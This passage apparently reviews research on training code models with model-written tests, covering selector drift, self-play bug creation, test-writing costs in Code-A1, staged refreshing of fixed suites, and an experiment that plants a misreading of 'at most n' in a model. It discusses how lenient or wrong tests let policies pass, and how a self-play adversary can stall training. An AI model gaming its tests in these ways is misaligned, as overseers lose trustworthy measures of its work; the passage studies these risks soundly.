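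But the selection rule is based on an assumption about how reliable the programs and tests are, and that reliability changes during training. Fan and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy selector drift. The loop worked without labelled problems, but using just 10 of them to adjust the rule increased the gain to 21.6%.

A similar risk exists when a model creates bugs for itself to repair. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) shows mathematically that the bug-creating side has strategies that can stop progress. Its experiments showed no sign of the repair side overfitting to the tests it could see.

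### Test-writing calls per question

Co-training needs far more generated text. In the Code-A1 experiments, each question came up three times, and the number of test-writing calls was:

| Arrangement | Each time a question comes up | Over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed KodCode suite | 0 | 0, after one to ten calls before training |
| Self-play | 8 | 24 |
| Code-A1 | 64 | 192 |

Code-A1 makes 64 calls because the test writer produces eight suites for each of eight programs. Over the full run, the test writer produces about 1.8 million suites, eight times the number of programs the policy writes. Only one eighth of the suites are used to update the test writer, and the rest only reward the policy. CURE generates 16 tests each time a question comes up, and Nunez and Najafirad's system generates 32 and keeps 16.

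The methods differ less in cost than in number of calls, because a call to a 1.5B model is much cheaper than one to GPT-4o. At HardTestGen's average of 23 cents per problem, tests for 9,688 questions would cost about $2,200. But a developer pays this once and can reuse the suite for every later policy, while Code-A1 has to write new tests in each run. Code-A1 also needs memory for two models during training. Wang and colleagues used eight GPUs for each method, and Code-A1 had to split them evenly between the policy and the test writer.

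### Refreshing a fixed suite between stages

A developer could also train in stages, keeping the test suite fixed during each stage and adding tests between stages. A frozen writer would read some of the policy's current programs and write tests to make them fail, and the pipeline would filter the new tests as before. With two rounds of new tests and one call for each of eight programs per round, this would take 16 calls per question, compared with 192 for Code-A1.

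The argument for freezing still applies within each stage, and it extends to the whole run if the developer uses an all-or-nothing reward and never removes old tests. A program must then pass every earlier test as well as the new ones, so the suite can't become more lenient. The remaining danger is a new test with a wrong expected output, which would reject correct programs. The developer can look for such tests before the next stage begins.

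Sol-Ver provides some evidence for working in stages, because its model writes new tests in every round. One test asked how many whole minutes there are in 3,781 seconds. The expected answer was 3 in the first round, 61 in the second and 63, the correct value, in the third. But the first round gave 86% of the total gain in LiveCodeBench problems solved. Lin and colleagues did not run a comparison that kept the first round's tests, so the later gains may have come from further training alone.

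Their results also suggest that old tests add little when the new ones come from a similar model. Requiring programs to pass the tests from both of the first two rounds raised accuracy on MBPP only from 51.0% to 51.1%. In Code-A1, by contrast, removing the store of past failures lowered the policy's score by 1.2 points. The policy had failed the stored tests, which may be why they were more useful.

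Which model writes a refresh could matter more than when it happens. In the experiment with the planted misreading of "at most n", the original model's answer key corrected the mistake but often led to a new one. When n was not in the list, the trained model sometimes counted the next larger number. Lists without n would expose this, but Chauhan and colleagues found them in only four of the 10,924 tasks written by the models with the planted error.

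They then asked for such lists explicitly. The model with the planted error produced none in 2,061 checkable tasks, while the original model produced them in 27% of its tasks. Part of this difference comes from the data used to plant the error, in which every example of the misreading used a list containing n. Still, a frozen model without that training could write the tests that the model with the error most needed but could not write itself.
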